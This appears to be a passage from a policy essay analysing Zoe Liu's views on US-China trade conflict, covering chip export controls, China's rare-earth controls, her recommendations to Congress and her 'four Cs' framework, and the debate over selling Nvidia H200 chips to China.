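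She also says Beijing can retreat only so far. Many Chinese commentators saw the 2020 trade deal as lopsided and compared it to the treaties that colonial powers negotiated with the Qing dynasty. Xi cannot risk another agreement that appears to favour the United States.

### What Liu thinks China wants

Liu sets out China's aims in three stages, and chips are central only to the first:

- In the short term, Beijing wants concessions on advanced technology that would speed up its development of semiconductors and make it less dependent on imports.
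- In the medium term, it wants to improve its technology, find new export markets and earn more from the goods it sells, so that the United States has less leverage.
- In the long term, it wants a trading and financial system strong enough to end Washington's power to impose sanctions on its own.

Liu described the long-term aim in most detail in 2024, when she called China's coalition against the dollar a vision that could not yet offer much practical help.

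Liu leaves the short-term aim unclear because she does not say which concessions she means. Beijing held up most H200 orders, and finished chips would do little to help SMIC make better chips anyway. If she means concessions on chipmaking equipment, which Washington still restricts, Beijing's treatment of the H200 is easier to understand, but its retaliation has not yet achieved that short-term aim.

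### Did the chip controls cause the mineral controls?

US chip restrictions caused some of China's mineral controls. NKK ties the controls of 2023 and 2024 mainly to those restrictions, and the 2025 controls to the tariff war. Liu's account is largely consistent with this. She presents the December 2024 ban as an immediate response to new chip restrictions and the April 2025 controls as a response to tariffs.

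In testimony to the same commission, Combs (2025) gives an explanation of China's rare earth controls that involves tariffs but not chips. China began by matching the American tariffs exactly. But it sells far more to the United States than it buys, so equal tariffs hurt China more, and it added the rare earth controls to make up the difference.

China's October 2025 mineral controls were only partly a response to US chip controls. The Affiliates Rule, which provoked them, is an export control that would have affected Chinese chip companies, but it covered subsidiaries of listed companies in every industry, so not all of China's mineral controls are a consequence of the chip controls.

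China had also started to build this leverage before October 2022. In 2020, Xi told officials to make international supply chains more dependent on China to deter foreigners from cutting off China's own supplies, according to *The trade conflict Xi has been waiting for* (2025). The chip controls gave Beijing a reason to use this leverage. Earlier American pressure may have encouraged China to build it. Liu points out that China first announced its own blacklist of foreign companies in May 2019, shortly after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List.

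However, China could use its mineral controls to bargain over chips, whatever had provoked them. The Diplomat's *China's Export Control Playbook* (2025) notes that Washington allowed some AI chip sales again after Beijing eased its controls on rare earths, and that this strengthened the view of rare earths as China's trump card. If the two decisions were linked, controls that China imposed because of tariffs helped it get chip restrictions loosened. NKK says that Chinese retaliation may also have helped bring Washington to the May 2025 talks.

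### How long can the mineral leverage last?

Critics of Beijing's strategy argue that China's leverage will shrink each time it is used, because buyers will look for other suppliers. UnHerd says Chinese controls may now make the United States work harder on its own minerals, just as American controls made China work harder on its own semiconductors. Chris McGuire and chip industry historian Chris Miller discussed on a ChinaTalk podcast how buying rare earths from friendly countries could undermine China's position.

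Liu would find it hard to reject this reasoning because she uses it to criticize Washington. She argues that US chip restrictions led China to do without American suppliers, and China's mineral restrictions should likewise lead American companies to do without Chinese ones.

Liu argues that replacing Chinese mineral supplies will take a long time. She told the 2024 hearing that the United States relied on China for more than half its supply of 25 minerals, and that moving a supply chain is much more complicated than moving house. She considered Washington's partnerships with other mineral producers necessary but not enough to secure new supplies quickly. China has also tried to slow its competitors down. In October 2025 it added processing technology to its export controls, threatening to withhold the know-how that other countries would need to build their own refineries.

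By calibrating its restrictions, China may also make its leverage last longer. While Chinese minerals are available, American manufacturers have less reason to pay more for supplies from elsewhere, and investors have less reason to finance new refineries. But a two-month suspension gives buyers little security, and the more often Beijing renews the threat, the more reason they have to find another supplier.

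## What does Liu want Washington and its allies to do?

Liu's most specific advice to Washington is about minerals and finance rather than chips. Four of the six recommendations below come from the end of her June 2024 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The earliest comes from Liu (2024), *Navigating Korea's Changing Trade Shifts with the United States and China*, and the latest from the end of *China's Long Economic War*.

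| Date | Who should act, and how | Problem | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | South Korea should develop cheaper ways to recycle minerals | Its industries depend on Chinese materials | Minerals |
| June 2024 | Congress should let the US development finance agency work in more countries | Seizing Russian state assets may reduce trust in the dollar | Sanctions |
| June 2024 | Congress should tighten scrutiny of cryptocurrency, especially stablecoins | Foreigners could use it to evade sanctions | Sanctions |
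| June 2024 | Congress should speed up permits for mineral projects and fund research on recycling and substitutes | The United States relies on China for minerals | Minerals |
| June 2024 | Congress should combine penalties with cooperation on climate, food security and disaster relief | Penalties alone push China to build a rival trade and financial system | Trade and finance |
| December 2025 | Washington should rebuild its credibility and offer Beijing "dilemmas rather than ultimatums" | Pressure has strengthened Beijing's resolve | General strategy |

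None of the six proposals is directly about chips. The mineral proposals come closest, because if the United States had other mineral suppliers, it could tighten its chip controls with less fear of retaliation. Liu's comment in Horowitz and colleagues criticises Trump's decision on the H200 chip but does not say what he should have done instead. She does not appear to have proposed a rule for which chips American companies may sell to China.

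### Penalties and incentives

The main aim of Liu's advice to Congress was to keep China inside the American-led financial system. A threat of financial sanctions works only on a country that needs dollars and the banks that handle them. Liu argued that China was building an alternative because it felt insecure in the existing system, and that punishing it without offering anything in return would speed this up.

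She applied the same reasoning to Russia. Congress had just passed the REPO Act, which lets the president confiscate Russian state assets to help Ukraine. Liu worried that governments would trust the dollar less if Washington took another state's money, and that this would eventually weaken American sanctions. She therefore wanted the US development finance agency, which works mainly in poorer countries, to offer more countries an alternative to Chinese state lending.

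Liu wanted Congress to keep penalties but add incentives in areas that "do not pose national security risks to the United States". She did not apply that test to chips herself, but advanced AI chips would fail it, which is consistent with her later objection to selling the H200.

In her interviews, Liu gives less advice and speculates more about what the two governments might agree to. In CFR's *China Reacts to Trump's Election, With Zoe Liu*, from December 2024, she said that China might offer to limit its own exports, as Japan did in the 1980s, which would give Trump a victory to announce. Some people in Beijing wanted a larger bargain that included Taiwan and technology, but Liu doubted they would get it. She also said that China had bought at most about 60 percent of what it promised under the 2020 trade deal. That is a good reason not to exchange chip controls for promises to buy American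 goods.

In May 2025, on CFR's *The U.S.-China Trade War, With Zoe Liu*, Liu said that Chinese visitors kept asking her what Trump's ultimate goal was. Beijing wanted to know whether Washington meant to deny China the right to develop. Clarity about chips might not reassure Beijing, however, because if Washington's goal is still the largest possible lead, an honest answer would confirm what Chinese officials fear.

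A year later the two presidents agreed in Beijing on a relationship of "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared their governments' accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington promoted deals on rare earths, aircraft and farm goods, while Beijing presented strategic stability as a doctrine.

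### The four Cs

*China's Long Economic War* gives Liu's fullest account of what Washington should be competing over. It borrows a checklist that banks use to decide whether to lend to a company, known as the four Cs, and applies it to countries:

- Capacity is what a country can do with its people, industry and resources. China produces about 3.6 million graduates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, more than four times the American total. But it depends on foreign buyers to absorb what its factories make.
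- Capital is the money a country can use to influence others. China holds more than $3.3 trillion in foreign exchange reserves, but the renminbi accounts for only 2 percent of the world's reserves, against 56 percent for the dollar.
- Character is how a country uses its capacity and capital abroad. Liu thinks China defines itself mostly by what it is not, such as Western or liberal, which attracts partners but few loyal ones.
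- Collateral, which she turns into credibility, is whether a country can persuade others that it will keep its promises. She considers this China's weakest point.

The essay first lists collateral as the fourth C but later replaces it. China and the World Program's *CWP alum Zoe Liu on the Pekinology Podcast discussing 'Understanding Chinese Power'* (2026), a summary of her March interview with CSIS, gives only credibility as the fourth C. In the interview, Liu explained that a borrower with an excellent record may not need to put up collateral, so a lender's demand for it reflects on the borrower's credibility.

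But lenders ask for collateral when they do not trust the borrower, so it is closer to a substitute for credibility than another name for it. Liu's "character" also overlaps with much of what credibility means. And the change loses an idea that fits the current truce rather well, because the controls that each government has suspended, and can bring back if the other breaks the agreement, work a little like collateral.

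### What the framework implies for chip controls

Chip controls target China's capacity by denying it something it needs to develop AI. Liu argues that capacity alone has never made a lasting superpower. She points to early twentieth-century Germany, Japan's decades of dominance in cars and electronics, and the Soviet Union, which collapsed despite its vast scientific and industrial sector. She also says the contest will not depend only on who has the best AI models.

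Liu's argument implies that Washington should not expect chip controls to decide its rivalry with China, and should worry about the damage they do to its credibility. Liu thinks American credibility is already falling. She cites Canada's announcement in October 2025 that it would double its exports to countries other than the United States, a kind of precaution that governments once took only against China.

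Liu's framework is reasonable as a warning against relying on one policy, but it is much less useful for choosing that policy, because she does not say how to weigh one C against another. For example, Washington could not use it to decide whether delaying Chinese AI by two years is worth annoying the Dutch. Her historical examples may also be a poor guide to AI. Other countries had decades to catch up with Japanese carmakers, but a lead in AI might matter much sooner.

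Liu also uses "credibility" in two senses. In the H200 comment it means that Beijing believes American threats, while in the essay it means that others believe a country's promises. A permanent ban on chip sales would make American threats more believable but could damage relations with allies whose companies lose Chinese customers. Selling H200s might please some of those companies but teach Beijing to wait for the next concession.

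### Why the controls need allies

The United States cannot enforce chip controls alone because no country makes advanced chips without foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron make other essential equipment. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips.

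Brookings' *How South Korea sees technology competition with China and export controls* describes Seoul's cooperation as important to American controls. But the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that every US treaty ally has enormous economic links with China, which make a joint technology policy increasingly difficult.

In an article on South Korea, Liu describes how companies deal with the problem in practice. The government wanted to cut the country's dependence on China for critical minerals from 80 percent to about 50 percent by 2030, while Korean battery makers were forming joint ventures with their Chinese suppliers. SK On and the Chinese company GEM, for example, planned to invest about $930 million in a plant for battery materials. These ventures gave the Korean companies steadier supplies and the Chinese companies a way around American rules on electric-vehicle subsidies. Liu called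 them useful for now but not a permanent remedy, since either government could change its rules.

Liu mentions chips only briefly in the article. She says that South Korean chipmakers depend on China for krypton, neon and xenon, which are gases used in manufacturing. Beijing could use this dependence to punish Seoul for joining American controls, but Liu does not discuss those controls, even when explaining why South Korea's exports to China fell by 20 percent in 2023.

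Four months later, Liu wrote about Japan and the European Union in *In Economic Security, Trade-Offs Abound* by Bollyky, Hill and colleagues (2024). Japan relies on exports and lacks the workers and resources to bring supply chains home, as Washington was trying to do. Closer alignment with the United States could hurt Japanese companies that do business in China. Brussels was proposing EU-wide controls on dual-use exports, but Liu expected member states to apply common rules unevenly because some depend on China much more than others. Goods would then escape control where enforcement was weak.

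Liu describes a trade-off for allies, who give up some freedom to make their own policy if they act together but end up with rules that work badly if they don't. Companies may also have to abandon factories they have already paid for. Samsung and SK Hynix, which run large memory-chip plants in China, are examples, though Liu does not name them.

Rules that China's commerce ministry issued in 2021 let Chinese companies sue for compensation when a business harms them by complying with foreign restrictions that Beijing considers unjustified. In 2024 Liu thought China lacked concrete ways to enforce its laws against foreign sanctions. By May 2025 she was predicting a "compliance nightmare" for multinationals, which could break Chinese law by obeying American export controls.

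None of this is a plan for allied chip controls. Neither article mentions the agreements with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment, and Liu seems to have said little about them elsewhere. She does not say what Washington should offer allies to make up for the business they lose. CSIS's *Resolving the Emerging Economic Security Trilemma* describes the difficulty with allies more directly. American subsidies for domestic chipmaking have made Japan, South Korea and the EU fear a subsidy race that would hurt their own industries, while Washington wants their help against China.

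### Tighter controls

Supporters of tighter controls want to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, close the gaps that smugglers and foreign data centres exploit, and persuade allies to do the same. Liu agrees with them that reopening H200 sales was a mistake, and her warning about uneven European enforcement supports their case for common rules. Allies also need to know which controls they are being asked to copy. It is hard for Washington to ask the Dutch to maintain strict limits now that it has allowed sales of the H200, which, according to CFR, has nine times the processing power that US export rules otherwise permitted.

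Liu disagrees with this camp about pressure. She writes in *China's Long Economic War* that success is unlikely to lie "in punitive actions against Beijing". Whether this is an argument against chip controls depends on their purpose. If Washington wants to change Chinese conduct, Beijing must believe its threats and expect concessions to bring relief. McGuire mainly wants China to have less computing power, which the controls can achieve even if Beijing resents them and concedes nothing, as long as they keep the chips and machines out of China.

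Liu usually treats controls as a source of leverage, so she rarely engages with this simpler purpose. Her concern about credibility still applies, because allies would have to turn down Chinese orders for years. But her objection to punishing Beijing is much weaker against a policy that does not depend on changing Beijing's mind.

### Continued sales

The Trump administration has argued that selling chips to China will keep the country "addicted" to American products and slow its efforts to make its own, according to *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*, a New York Times opinion article that rejects the argument. Supporters of the argument also say the risk is limited because the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip. ITIF noted that Nvidia planned to follow Blackwell with the better Rubin generation in 2026.

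Liu's work on trade and finance supports the case for selling chips to China more than she acknowledges. In 2024 she wanted China to stay in the dollar system so that sanctions would keep their force, and she warned that moving supply chains out of China "could cost the West long-term leverage". The case for selling chips also rests on the idea that a country has more power over its customers than over countries it doesn't trade with.

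She rejects it for chips because she thinks Beijing will buy them only until it can replace them. When CSIS asked her in February 2026 why Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases that Washington now allowed, she called this "man-made scarcity", meant to force companies to invest in domestic technology. She said it also showed that China was not yet self-sufficient, since Beijing no longer needs such restrictions for electric vehicles. She did not think the two countries could return to a time when each was happy to rely on the other.

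It is plausible to treat chips and dollars differently because China can order its own companies to buy Chinese chips, but it cannot replace the dollar without persuading its trading partners to use something else. Those companies may still want American chips. The *Times* article says that they jumped at the chance to buy H200s, and that DeepSeek had reportedly tried and failed to train a new system on Chinese chips that summer. It also cites reports that China would invest another $70 billion in domestic production.

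Liu's preference for dilemmas over ultimatums does not determine whether Washington should sell the chips or ban them, either. The H200 offer gave Beijing a dilemma, since it could buy the chips and prolong its dependence or refuse them and leave its AI companies short of computing power. A strict ban creates one too, because China must choose between spending enormous sums on its own chip industry and accepting slower progress in AI. To choose between selling and banning, Washington would need to know how powerful a chip it could safely sell, in what quantity, and what would make it stop selling.
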